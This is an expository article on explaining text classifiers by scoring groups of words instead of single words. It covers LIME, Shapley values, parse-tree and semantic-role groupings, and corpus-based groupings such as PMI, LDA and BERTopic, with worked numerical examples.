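# Grouping Words and Phrases to Explain the Decisions of Text Classifiers

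## Explaining a text classifier word by word, and what changes with groups

A text classifier assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and inspecting those numbers does not show why a particular review was labelled positive. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain single decisions without inspecting them, most commonly by scoring parts of the text. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, call this approach feature attribution. Each score, or attribution, measures how much one part of the input pushed the classifier towards its decision. The scores are usually shown as a heatmap, with stronger colours on the parts that mattered more.

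Explanations of text classifiers nearly always score individual words. Many researchers think the word is the wrong unit and instead score groups, which are sets of words from the input that share a single score.

### What the classifier puts out

For each label, the classifier computes a raw number called the logit. A final step, the softmax function, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Probabilities are easy to read, but they flatten out near 0 and 1, which makes it awkward to measure how much a word shifts the prediction. Log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, avoid this problem. A value of 0 means even odds, positive values favour the label and negative values count against it. A rise in probability from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, more than the 0.41 added by a rise from 0.50 to 0.60.

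Methods differ in whether they explain a label's probability or its logit. LIME, a popular method described below, uses probabilities. The software library presented in *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) uses logits by default, because softmax can lower one label's probability merely when another label's logit rises.

The rest of this section uses an invented example, in which someone runs a sentiment classifier on the text "not bad" and on every shorter version of it.

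| Text | Log-odds of "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0.50 |
| not | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| bad | −2 | 0.12 |
| not bad | +1.5 | 0.82 |

### Three ways to score a word

The simplest recipe is leave-one-out: delete a word, run the classifier again, and take the drop in output as the word's score. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a version of it to compare three kinds of neural network on film reviews, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when a word disappears. For "not bad", deleting "not" leaves "bad", so "not" scores 1.5 − (−2) = +3.5. Deleting "bad" leaves "not", so "bad" scores 1.5 − (−0.5) = +2. Both numbers are correct answers to the question "what happens if this word goes?", but they sum to 5.5, and the classifier only produced 1.5. Each word has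 collected the credit for the whole phrase. (On the probability scale the scores are 0.70 and 0.44, which add up to more than a probability can be.)

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes many words at once. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) later worked out what its standard implementation does with text. LIME makes about 5,000 copies of the document. For each copy, it randomly draws how many distinct words to delete, then which ones, and removes every occurrence of them. It runs the classifier on all the copies and weights each copy by its similarity to the original. Under the default setting, a copy missing half its words counts about half as much as an intact one. LIME then fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, and the formula's coefficients are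 the word scores. The user sees only the few largest scores.

A linear formula adds a separate contribution for each word, but in "not bad" the effect of each word depends on the other. Suppose the fit uses log-odds and includes each of the four versions in the table once. With equal weights, "not" gets +1.5 and "bad" gets 0, and the formula predicts 0.5 for the full phrase where the classifier gave 1.5. If the empty text gets almost no weight, as it would under a strong preference for near-complete copies, the scores become +3.5 and +2, the same as with leave-one-out. Mardaoui and Garreau also found that scores depend on the weighting in a real run, where the word "came" had a negative score with a narrow weighting and a positive one with a wider weighting. They know of no principled way to choose. They also proved that LIME behaves well on simple classifiers. If a classifier answers "yes"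 only when several given words are all present, those words get large and equal scores and the rest get scores near zero.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the units of the text. Imagine adding them one at a time to an empty input, and note how much the output changes when unit i arrives. That change depends on what is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders of arrival:

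$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all n units, S is any set of units without i, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the units in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the units in which exactly the units in S come before i.

Two words can be added in two orders. "Not" changes the log-odds by −0.5 when it is added first and by +3.5 when it is added after "bad", which averages to +1.5. "Bad" contributes −2 when it is added first and +2 when it is added second, which averages to 0. The scores now sum to 1.5, the combined effect of the two words. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among explanations that simply add up scores, only the Shapley value always has this property along with two others: a unit absent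 from the input gets zero, and a unit's score never falls when the classifier changes so that the unit contributes at least as much as before in every context. LIME's default weights do not produce Shapley values, and the paper shows which weights would.

The arithmetic is correct, but the scores are misleading. A reader who sees +1.5 on "not" and 0 on "bad" will conclude that "not" is mildly positive and "bad" is irrelevant. In fact, "not" alone is slightly negative, and "bad" moves the output by 2 in one direction or the other whenever it appears. Most of the effect comes from the interaction between the two words, which a list of word scores cannot show. An interaction is the part of a joint effect left over after adding the separate effects.

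### Scoring groups

Treating "not bad" as one unit removes the problem. The phrase is either present or absent, and its score is 1.5 − 0 = +1.5. In a two-word text, this score merely repeats the output. It becomes informative in a longer review, where the output also depends on phrases such as "thin plot" and "too long".

Every method that scores groups goes through the same three steps:

1. Form the groups. Often they make a partition, a division of the text in which every word belongs to exactly one group. A group whose words stand next to each other is a span, but nothing in the later steps requires adjacency.
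2. Remove or keep each group whole, and run the classifier on the results.
3. Score each group from the outputs, by leave-one-out, a LIME-style fit, the Shapley value or something similar.

Only the first step is new. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods differ in just three choices: how they remove a part of the input, which output they measure, and how they turn the changes into scores. Any part of the input can serve as the unit. Lundberg and Lee represent the input as a row of on/off switches, and a switch can stand for a word, a phrase or a paragraph. LIME already worked this way for images in 2016, switching patches of similar neighbouring pixels on and off.

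Even word scores depend on grouping. Modern classifiers split text into tokens, which are often fragments of words. Poché and colleagues merge these into words by default because the fragments are hard to interpret. LIME merges all occurrences of the same word.

Grouping words also reduces the computation. Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the classifier on every subset of units, which takes 1,048,576 runs for a sentence of 20 words but only 32 if those words are grouped into five phrases. However, redrawing the groups can change the Shapley values even of units that stay the same.

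### What "removing" a word means

All of this assumes that a word can be removed. A classifier has no setting for an absent word, so the text itself has to be changed, and each way of changing it has a drawback. Deleting the word can leave ungrammatical text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This movie is great", which becomes "This movie great" without "is". Using a neutral filler, such as a padding token or a row of zeros in place of the word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network), keeps the length the same but produces an input unlike anything in the training data.

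In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain why that matters with a thought experiment. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains its predictions by replacing the word with a special MASK token. Every explanation depends on the classifier's output for MASK, which never occurred in training. That output reflects the network's random starting weights and the training settings, not anything the classifier learned about sentiment.

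The natural remedy is to replace the word with others that could have stood there. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, did this with BERT, a language model that can fill gaps in a sentence. They averaged the classifier's output over the likely substitutes and reported better word scores than when they replaced the word with zeros or an "unknown word" token. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, repeated the work on three datasets and found no evidence that it beats plain deletion on tests that don't favour one way of removing words. They also found that a word can score near zero, however much the classifier relies on it, if its neighbours make it easy to predict. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 based on the other words, so the likely substitute is "hot" itself and the output hardly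 changes. The score for "hot" stayed near zero even when they scrambled the classifier's final layer.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words by applying each to random tokens and measuring how far accuracy fell. It fell least with the MASK token and with a setting that makes the network ignore a position. Zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than MASK, and substitutes from a language model were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here, because a fluent substitute may change what a sentence means, in which case a wrong label doesn't show that the input looked strange. The remedy they favour is to train the classifier on additional copies of the texts with most of the words missing, which almost eliminates the differences between the methods but lowers accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average. This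 is of little use for explaining a classifier that already exists.

The question is more pressing for groups, because removing a group leaves a larger gap in the text. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one token lowered accuracy by between 1.1 and 4.9 points, depending on the dataset, and deleting about half the tokens, as LIME does, lowered it by between 16 and 26. The effect of removing a short phrase presumably falls in between. They suggest that BERT's substitutes may be more useful for phrases than for words. A plausible reason is that removing all of "hot air balloons" also removes the neighbouring words that would let BERT guess each one.

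### The complaints about single words

Critics of word-by-word explanations usually point to negation, with "not bad" as the standard example. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) use it to criticize their own earlier method, LIME. LIME gave "not" a positive score in "This movie is not bad", and a reader who applied that score to a sentence with "not good" would make the wrong prediction. Their replacement, also called Anchors, returns a rule instead of scores: if "not" and "bad" are both present, the classifier will predict "positive" at least 95% of the time, whatever the other words are.

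No fixed score can capture the effect of a negating word, because that effect depends on what follows. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) lists sentiment scores of −0.542 for "never good", −0.112 for "never easy" and +0.666 for "never better", although the words combined with negators in such phrases had similar scores on their own. Other kinds of words cause the same problem. Li and colleagues looked for words whose removal helped a network reach the right label, and one they found was "enjoying", in a negative review whose author kept thinking "i should be enjoying this", where the word that matters is "should".

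Synonyms cause a different problem. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and the log-odds rise from 0 to 2 whether one or both are present. Leave-one-out scores each word at zero, because removing only one leaves the log-odds at 2. The Shapley value gives them 1 each. With five such synonyms, each gets only 0.4, so another word that scores 0.5 will rank above all of them on the heatmap, even though together they contribute four times as much. If the synonyms were scored as a group, the group would get the full 2.

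Anchors has the same limitation. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) built a toy classifier that says "positive" if a review contains "good", or contains both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, LIME gave "not" and "bad" equal scores and "good" a higher one. Anchors returned only "good", because that word is enough for a positive prediction. Another of their classifiers requires both "very" and "good". When a text contained "very" four times, Anchors reported both words, but with a fifth "very" it reported only "good". This happens because Anchors removes each copy separately, with probability one half. All four copies vanish together about 6% of the time, so "good" alone misses the 95% requirement. All five vanish only about 3% of the time, so "good" alone meets it. LIME has no such threshold because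 it treats the copies as one unit. Whether a method groups repeated words can therefore visibly change the explanation, though neither method is presented as making a choice about grouping.

The last common complaint is that isolated words can be hard for the reader to interpret. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 that nobody can take in hundreds of weighted words, so LIME shows only a handful. But these can come from anywhere in the text. In a 300-word passage, six coloured words may fall in six different sentences, and a highlighted "stone" means little to someone who does not notice that it belonged to "stepping stone". This complaint seems weaker than the one about negation, because an isolated word is sometimes exactly what the reader needs. Phrases would have added nothing when, in the same paper, LIME revealed that a classifier told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94%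 accuracy by relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host".

### Where the groups could come from

If words should go together, someone or something has to decide which ones, and the proposals differ a good deal.

One approach takes the groups from grammar. A parser finds either constituents, which are word sequences that a grammar treats as units, such as noun phrases, or semantic roles, which are the parts that phrases play in an event (who acted, on what, when, where). A second approach uses a large collection of texts to group words that tend to occur in the same documents or in similar surroundings, wherever they stand in the sentence. A third uses the classifier's outputs to group words whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, which would pick out "not bad" without any knowledge of English. A fourth groups word occurrences that lie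 close together in one of the network's hidden layers. Some researchers would rather let the people who read the explanation choose the groups, such as doctors who already sort symptoms into categories. Others would keep single words, arguing that any grouping brings in assumptions that may not match how the classifier works.

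## Groups taken from grammar and semantic roles

A text is already divided into sentences, clauses and phrases. Using these as the groups is the obvious first approach, and it has considerable advantages.

People already read in phrases and clauses, so a score on "the thin plot" is easier to understand than a joint score on "the", "too" and "slight". Chen and Jordan (2019) base *LS-Tree* on this point, arguing that people are unlikely to accept arbitrary combinations of words as an explanation and that the combinations should therefore come from a parse tree. Grammar also fixes the groups before anyone runs the classifier. A review then has the same groups whichever classifier labels it, which makes classifiers easier to compare, and nobody can choose groups to make a method score better.

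Deleting a whole unit is also more likely to leave a grammatical sentence. For example, deleting "Sherry" from "Charlie sold a book to Sherry last week" leaves "Charlie sold a book to last week", which is ungrammatical, while deleting "to Sherry" leaves an ordinary sentence. Since unnatural inputs can distort the classifier's output, scores should be more trustworthy when the remaining text is natural. This doesn't work for every unit, because deleting "sold" also makes the sentence ungrammatical. Some of the methods below replace words with filler instead of deleting them, and so lose most of this advantage.

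Using linguistic units does not settle how large the groups should be. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) traces the dispute over what counts as a linguistic unit to at least the early 20th century, and even the word's status as a unit is still contested. The groups proposed for explanations range from whole sentences to short phrases.

### Sentences and clauses

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent argument for using the sentence as the unit of explanation, though they study language models that write text rather than classifiers. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, they try to identify which sentences of a prompt led to a given sentence of the response. They treat the sentence as the smallest unit worth scoring because it expresses a complete thought, and they cite Gottlob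 Frege's context principle, that a word has a definite meaning only within a proposition.

Their method trains two small networks. The first learns to give a low number, called the energy, to prompts and responses that belong together, and a high one to mismatched pairs. The second learns to pick prompt sentences that have low energy with the chosen part of the response, while the sentences left over have high energy. Its training also penalizes long selections. Training takes 20,000 calls to the language model, after which the second network needs none. LIME needs about 1,000 calls for each prompt of 15 sentences, so it reaches the same total after about 20 prompts.

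To test the picks, Rezaee and colleagues had two language models write short biographies from lists of facts. They then reran each model on the picked facts alone and on the remaining facts alone, and measured how strongly each new text implied the original sentence. The gap between the two scores was 0.11 for Llama 3.1 and 0.23 for Gemma 2. A sentence-level version of LIME did slightly better, at 0.13 and 0.25, and much better when they measured similarity of wording and meaning instead (0.30 against 0.02 for both models). The new method needs less computation than LIME but is no more accurate. Every method in the comparison scored sentences, so the case for sentences over words remains philosophical. The paper's examples also weaken that case, because automatic splitting produced "sentences" such as "fuel octane.", which is not a complete thought.

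Sentence groups help explain a classifier's decision only when the text has more than one sentence to compare. Many of these studies use IMDB film reviews, which average 326 words and have plenty of sentences. Texts in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, another common collection, average 20 words, and most are a single sentence.

Splitting at punctuation marks gives smaller pieces and needs no parser. In one Treebank review, the writer concedes that Henry Kissinger may be no guiltier than other statesmen of the time, then adds that "he'd sure make a courtroom trial great fun to watch". A comma separates the concession from the praise. But punctuation does not reliably show structure. "Funny but perilously slight" has no comma where the sentiment changes, and in "a slow, dull, overlong film" the commas separate words that belong together.

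### Constituents, merged level by level

A constituency parser finds the phrases that punctuation misses. It arranges a sentence as a tree, with words at the bottom, phrases above them, larger phrases above those and the whole sentence at the top. Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022), in *GrammarSHAP*, a workshop paper, use every level of the tree:

1. Parse each sentence, and begin with every word as its own group.
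2. Make many copies of the text, each with a different selection of groups replaced by MASK tokens. A group always disappears whole.
3. Run the classifier on the copies and fit a linear formula to the outputs, using the weights that Lundberg and Lee showed to produce Shapley values. The coefficients are the group scores.
4. Move up one level of the tree, merge the groups that now form a larger phrase, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
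5. Stop when each sentence is a single group.

The four words of "The storytelling was amazing" first form the groups "the storytelling", "was" and "amazing", then "the storytelling" and "was amazing", and finally the whole sentence, and the reader can inspect any level.

The groups are not always what a reader would expect. In "This movie is not bad", standard parsers place "is", "not" and "bad" side by side under one verb phrase instead of joining "not" to "bad". The smallest constituent that contains the negation is therefore "is not bad". The extra word is harmless here, but a longer predicate would add more words to the group.

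Mosca and colleagues tested the method on a sentiment classifier for film reviews. On a laptop, it took an average of 183 seconds to explain each of 20 texts. Computing word scores with the standard software and adding them up along the tree took 3,554 seconds, while a method that merges pieces two at a time took 2 seconds. They compared the explanations by eye and found that only their method showed both the praise and the criticism in a mixed review in detail.

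Grammar probably does not explain all of that. The slower rival method scores a word by swapping in material from other texts, and it highlighted only words that supported the overall classification. The grammatical method had the same fault until its designers switched to MASK tokens, which also made it 60 times faster. The comparison with the two-at-a-time method, which already used MASK tokens, is a fairer test of grammar, but it relies on a few pictures. The paper lists quantitative evaluation as the first priority for future work.

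### LS-Tree

LS-Tree also starts from a constituency tree but puts a different question to the classifier: at which nodes of the tree does it do more than add up the parts? Chen and Jordan first give each word a score, chosen so that the scores of the words under a node add up as nearly as possible to the classifier's output on that node:

$$\min_{\psi}\ \sum_{S \in T} \Big[\, v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \psi_i \Big]^2$$

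T is the collection of word sets found at the nodes of the tree, v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present, minus the output for an empty text, and ψ<sub>i</sub> is the score of word i. The procedure is as follows:

1. Parse the sentence and list the words under each node.
2. Run the classifier once per node, with filler in place of all other words. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the length of the sentence.
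3. Find the word scores by least squares, as in the formula.
4. Work down from the top of the tree. At each node that joins several parts, set aside all the larger nodes that contain it, then fit the word scores once with the node and once without it. The node's interaction score is the total change in the word scores. For a single word, the score is simply the output on that word alone.

Larger nodes have to go in step 4 because they contain the same phrase and would mask its effect.

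In the "not bad" example, the three nodes have log-odds of −0.5 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +1.5 for the phrase. The best fit gives "not" a score of +0.83 and "bad" a score of −0.67. Without the phrase node, the two words would keep their own values of −0.5 and −2, so including it raises each score by 1.33, and the phrase gets an interaction score of 2.67. A reader can see from this score that the two words interact, which the Shapley values of +1.5 and 0 did not reveal.

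Chen and Jordan justify the word scores by linking them to the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that averages a unit's effect over all subsets of the other units, giving each subset equal weight. A least-squares fit over all subsets yields Banzhaf values if the formula includes a constant term, but theirs has none. For "not bad", where the tree contains every non-empty subset, their formula gives +0.83 and −0.67, while the Banzhaf values are +1.5 and 0. The interaction scores are still usable, but the theoretical guarantee does not cover the method as written.

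The experiments covered four sentiment classifiers on three collections of reviews. One classifier only added up word weights, and its interaction scores were correctly zero at every phrase. The others, including one built on BERT, showed strong interactions around words of contrast. In BERT, the phrase that joins "but" to its surroundings scored 2.1 times the average node on the Treebank and 3.4 times on IMDB. In a review where "while" meant "whereas", the phrase around it scored 2.2 times the average, compared with less than 0.1 times in two reviews where it concerned time. These three reviews illustrate the difference but do not test it. The word "not" also scored highly by itself, at over four times the average on the Treebank, perhaps because it is more common in negative reviews. Chen and Jordan did not compare constituents with other groups of similar size, so their results show that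 classifiers combine words at some points where constituents join, but not that grammar gives the best groups.

### SyntaxShap

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, without grouping words into phrases, and has the main verb at the top. In the sentence about Charlie, "sold" is on the first level, "Charlie", "book", "to" and "week" are on the second, and "a", "Sherry" and "last" are on the third.

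Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, use the levels to decide which combinations of words to try. A combination may contain any selection of words from one level, provided that it also contains every word from the levels above and none from below. A word's score is its average effect when it joins the permitted combinations that reach no lower than its own level:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{S} \big[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \big]$$

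Here f is the model's output and N<sub>i</sub> is the number of such combinations. "Sherry" has 20, whereas the ordinary Shapley value would use 128. However, the scores no longer add up to the output. A weighted version also divides each score by the word's level, on the assumption that words near the top matter more.

SyntaxShap scores single words and was designed for next-word prediction, not classification, but its use of grammar could be adapted to groups. However, it uses little of the grammar. It treats two words on the same level of the syntax tree alike, even if they are on different branches and unrelated.

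The results were mixed. Amara and colleagues kept the highest-scored half of each sentence and measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next words changed. On all three datasets with Mistral 7B, SyntaxShap caused less change than every other method, including one derived from HEDGE, which forms groups from interactions measured in the model. But leave-one-out and approximate Shapley values did worse with this model than choosing words at random, so the comparison was a weak test. With the smaller GPT-2, leave-one-out was clearly better than SyntaxShap, with a change of about 0.25 against 0.35 on two of the three datasets.

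### Semantic roles

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit Contextual Semantics for Text Comprehension*, illustrate semantic role labelling with the sentence about Charlie:

| Phrase | Role |
|---|---|
| Charlie | the seller |
| sold | the event |
| a book | the thing sold |
| to Sherry | the buyer |
| last week | the time |

Suppose a bookshop has a classifier that sorts messages into sales and enquiries. The five phrases cover the whole sentence without overlapping, so each can get its own score. An explanation could then show that the thing sold had the largest effect and the time had none.

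These phrases are all constituents too. Role labelling chooses which level of constituent to use and names each group. The names stay the same when the wording changes, so Charlie is the seller and Sherry is the buyer in both "Charlie sold a book to Sherry" and "A book was sold to Sherry by Charlie". Someone checking the classifier could average the scores of phrases labelled "time" over thousands of messages, which is impossible with unnamed phrases.

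Semantic roles are hard to use as groups when a sentence has several verbs, because each verb has its own set of roles. The sets overlap, so they cannot all belong to one partition. In "The director wanted to make a thriller", "a thriller" is the thing made, but it is also part of the thing wanted. Zhang and colleagues, who fed roles to a reading-comprehension system as extra input, kept only the set that labelled the most words. Sentences without a verb have no roles, so roles cannot be used to group the words in "Funny but perilously slight" and many other short reviews.

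No study seems to have grouped attributions by semantic role and measured the result. *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya, 2025) comes closest. It uses a parser to mark the main verb and its most important arguments in requests to chatbots, where the classifier must recognize what the user wants. In "Where can I watch the television show The Private Affairs of Bel Ami?", the marked words are "watch television show". Three language experts who saw only the marked words named the right intent 96% of the time for travel requests and 98% for general ones.

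The classifiers relied on other words. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya compared the marked words with the five that each classifier weighted most, using F1, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. For BERT it was 0.32 on the travel requests and 0.41 on the others. The marked passages averaged about four words, so F1 could not reach 1, but these figures are still low. When asked how many types of aircraft there were at the Charlotte airport, BERT relied on "airport", a more common topic in its training data than "aircraft". The study marked words and did not score any role as a group. Still, it suggests that the parts of a sentence that tell people what it means may not be the ones the classifier relies on.

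### Semantic extents

Klöser, Büsgen and colleagues (2023) tested the same suspicion directly in *Explaining Relation Classification Models with Semantic Extents*. In relation classification, the classifier receives a sentence with two marked expressions and names the relation between them, such as employer and employee. The researchers looked for the smallest part of the sentence that determines the answer, which they call the semantic extent.

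They start with the two expressions alone and add words in an order based on grammar: first the words that depend on either expression, then the verbs on the path between the two in the dependency tree, then everything else between the two expressions, and finally the rest of the sentence. In "He had previously worked at NBC Entertainment", a person who sees only "He" and "NBC Entertainment" might think he visited the company. Adding "worked" rules that out, but adding only "at" does not. For a classifier, the process stops once the classifier confidently gives the same answer as for the full sentence.

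Two annotators worked through 220 sentences this way and nearly always needed some context. The RoBERTa classifier often needed only the two expressions. It also scored higher on those sentences (an F1 of 0.86, against 0.77 on the rest), because certain pairs of expressions nearly always have the same relation in the dataset. To check that the classifier was ignoring the context, Klöser and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite sentences to change the relation but keep the expressions. RoBERTa changed its answer for 41% of the rewrites of sentences where it had needed only the expressions, and for 84% of the others.

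This is probably the best evidence for using grammar, although the method does not score groups. A standard alternative, which removes the least influential words one at a time, rarely reduced the input to the two expressions and so missed the shortcut. The adversarial test used only 12 pairs of expressions in each condition, and fragments like "He NBC Entertainment" are odd inputs. But the rewrites, which were full sentences, supported the same conclusion.

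### Does the classifier use grammar?

RoBERTa's shortcut suggests that every method in this section could be misleading. If a classifier ignores sentence structure, explaining its decisions with grammatical groups makes them look more structured than they are.

Language models seem to use some grammar. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly pairs of words interact when a model predicts another word. Among pairs equally far apart in the text, those closer together in the dependency tree interacted more. The effect was stronger in BERT, which predicts missing words, than in GPT-2, which predicts the next word. In both models, interactions weakened quickly with distance from the predicted word, and Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat distant context roughly as a bag of words. Grammatical groups may therefore suit some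 models better than others.

Language models also represent semantic roles, though incompletely. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained small models on Wikipedia text and asked them questions such as "Who took a walk?" With the pre-trained layers frozen, the largest model reached an F1 of 45%, compared with 26% when those layers were random and 66% after full training on the task. But a network can contain such information without using it to classify a review, and neither study examined text classifiers. LS-Tree's results on "but" are more relevant because they came from trained sentiment classifiers.

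### Parser errors and distant words

Parsers make mistakes, and their accuracy depends on how the text is divided and labelled. In *Representing and Parsing Korean Constituency Structure at Different Levels of Granularity* (2026), the F1 for the smallest phrases was 79% when the parser received whole space-separated words and 91% when it received their meaningful parts with more detailed labels. The advantage carried over to larger phrases, so mistakes in small phrases can distort the larger groups that contain them. Amara and colleagues recommend SyntaxShap only for simple English sentences, because the parser they used is less accurate in other languages. Zhang and colleagues' role labeller had an F1 of 85% on a standard English test.

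If a parser wrongly joins two words, the resulting group is unhelpful, but its score still correctly measures the effect of removing those words together.

Related words can also be far apart, which is a more basic problem because even a perfect parser would not solve it. In "The ending let the whole cast down", "let" and "down" form one expression, but the smallest constituent containing both also contains "the whole cast". A dependency tree links the two words directly, and a method could build groups from such links, but SyntaxShap uses only the tree's levels. Neither kind of tree links words in different sentences. Chen and Jordan parse each sentence separately and join the trees under one extra node, so if "superb" is in a review's first sentence and "wonderful" is in its last, the only unit that contains both words is the whole review. They leave interactions between sentences out of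 their experiments.

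## Groups taken from words that occur together

An explanation method can use a large collection of texts, or corpus, to group words that a parser leaves apart. For example, it can group "superb" and "wonderful" at opposite ends of a review because both appear in similar reviews and next to similar words. The grouped words can be any distance apart, so an explanation can score "battery", "charge" and "hours" as one unit even if they appear in the second, sixth and ninth sentences of a phone review.

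The groups also stay the same across documents, so, as with semantic roles, someone checking the classifier can average a group's score over thousands of texts. Since the words in a group share a subject, a person can name the group after it, and "battery: −1.4" is quicker to read than coloured words scattered through a text. However, these groups usually come from the corpus alone, not from the classifier's behaviour, so the classifier may not treat the words in a group alike.

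### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words share a document with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x, y) = \log_2 \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here p(x) is the share of documents that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. Suppose that in 1,000 reviews "battery" occurs in 100, "charge" in 80 and both in 40. Unrelated words with these frequencies would occur together in 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 of the reviews, or 8 reviews. "Battery" and "charge" occur together in 40, so their PMI is log₂(0.04 / 0.008) = 2.32. A PMI of 0 means that the words are unrelated, and a negative PMI means that they occur together less often than unrelated words would.

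PMI is unreliable for rare words. Two misspellings that each occur once, in the same review, have a PMI of 9.97, far above the score for "battery" and "charge". PMI also misses many synonyms, since a reviewer who has written "superb" may not need "wonderful" as well. It only scores pairs, which someone still has to turn into groups. The methods below form the groups directly.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

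A topic is a set of words, usually weighted, that tend to occur in the same documents. The best-known way to find topics is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which dates from 2003. It starts from a simplified story of how documents come about, which Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn (2026), in *ProToMEx*, set out as follows:

1. Draw a mixture of topics for the document, such as 70% battery, 20% screen and 10% price.
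2. For each word position, draw one topic from that mixture.
3. Draw a word from that topic's list of word probabilities.

Although people don't write this way, an algorithm can work backwards from the documents to the topic mixtures and word lists that would make them likely. It starts by assigning every word to a random topic, as *Combining Language and Topic Models for Hierarchical Text Classification* (2025) explains. One common version then revisits the words one at a time and picks a new topic for each. The probability of picking a topic is proportional to the topic's share of the document times the word's share of the topic.

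Suppose "charge" makes up 5% of the battery topic, 3% of the price topic and none of the others. In a review that is 70% battery and 10% price, the products are 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 for battery and 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003 for price, so LDA assigns "charge" to the battery topic with a probability of 92%. In a review that is 10% battery and 60% price, it assigns the word to the price topic with a probability of 78%. LDA can therefore separate two meanings of a word. After many passes the assignments stabilize, and placing each word of a text in its most probable topic partitions the text's words into groups.

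With LDA, someone has to choose the number of topics in advance. LDA also ignores word order, so it cannot identify which word a "not" modifies.

### Clusters of word embeddings

Another approach groups words that have similar neighbours, whether or not they ever meet. It uses static embeddings, which do not change with the sentence a word is in:

1. Train a small network to predict words from the words around them. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar numbers.
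2. Choose a number of clusters and place a starting point for each.
3. Assign every word to the nearest point, move each point to the average of its words, and repeat until the clusters stop changing.
4. In the text to be explained, put words from the same cluster in the same group.

*Information Retrieval in long documents* (Mbate Mekontchou, Fotsoh and colleagues, 2023) clusters embeddings with its own algorithm to improve document search. This lets the search use the meanings of words as well as their spelling. The underlying idea is older than embeddings. *Distributional Clustering of English Words* (Pereira, Tishby and Lee, 1993) described each noun by the verbs that take it as a direct object and grouped nouns with similar profiles. "Wine" and "beer" would be grouped together because people drink, pour and spill both.

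Such clusters include synonyms that PMI misses. But "charge" has only one embedding, so it stays in the same cluster whether the review is about batteries or prices. Embeddings from inside a classifier change with the sentence, but clusters of these embeddings reflect the classifier more than the corpus.

### BERTopic

BERTopic, which Grootendorst (2022) introduced in *BERTopic*, clusters whole documents first and looks for the words afterwards:

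1. A language model turns each document into one embedding. The default model produces 384 numbers, according to *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026).
2. Another algorithm compresses these into fewer numbers, which makes clustering easier.
3. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for dense regions. It decides the number of clusters itself and leaves isolated documents out.
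4. BERTopic joins all the documents in a cluster into one long text and weights each word by how typical it is of that cluster.

The weight in step 4 is a version of TF-IDF, a standard way of favouring words that are frequent in one place and rare elsewhere:

$$W_{t,c} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,c} \cdot \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right)$$

Here tf<sub>t,c</sub> is the number of times word t occurs in cluster c, tf<sub>t</sub> is the number of times it occurs in all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose 50 clusters average 10,000 words each. If "the" occurs 600 times in the battery cluster and 30,000 times overall, its weight is 173. If "battery" occurs 300 times in that cluster and 400 times overall, its weight is 977, although it occurs half as often in the cluster as "the".

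BERTopic's word rankings do not yet divide the words of a text into groups, because a word can rank highly in several clusters and most words rank highly in none. Forming groups requires an extra rule, such as placing each word in the cluster where it has the most weight and leaving low-weight words on their own.

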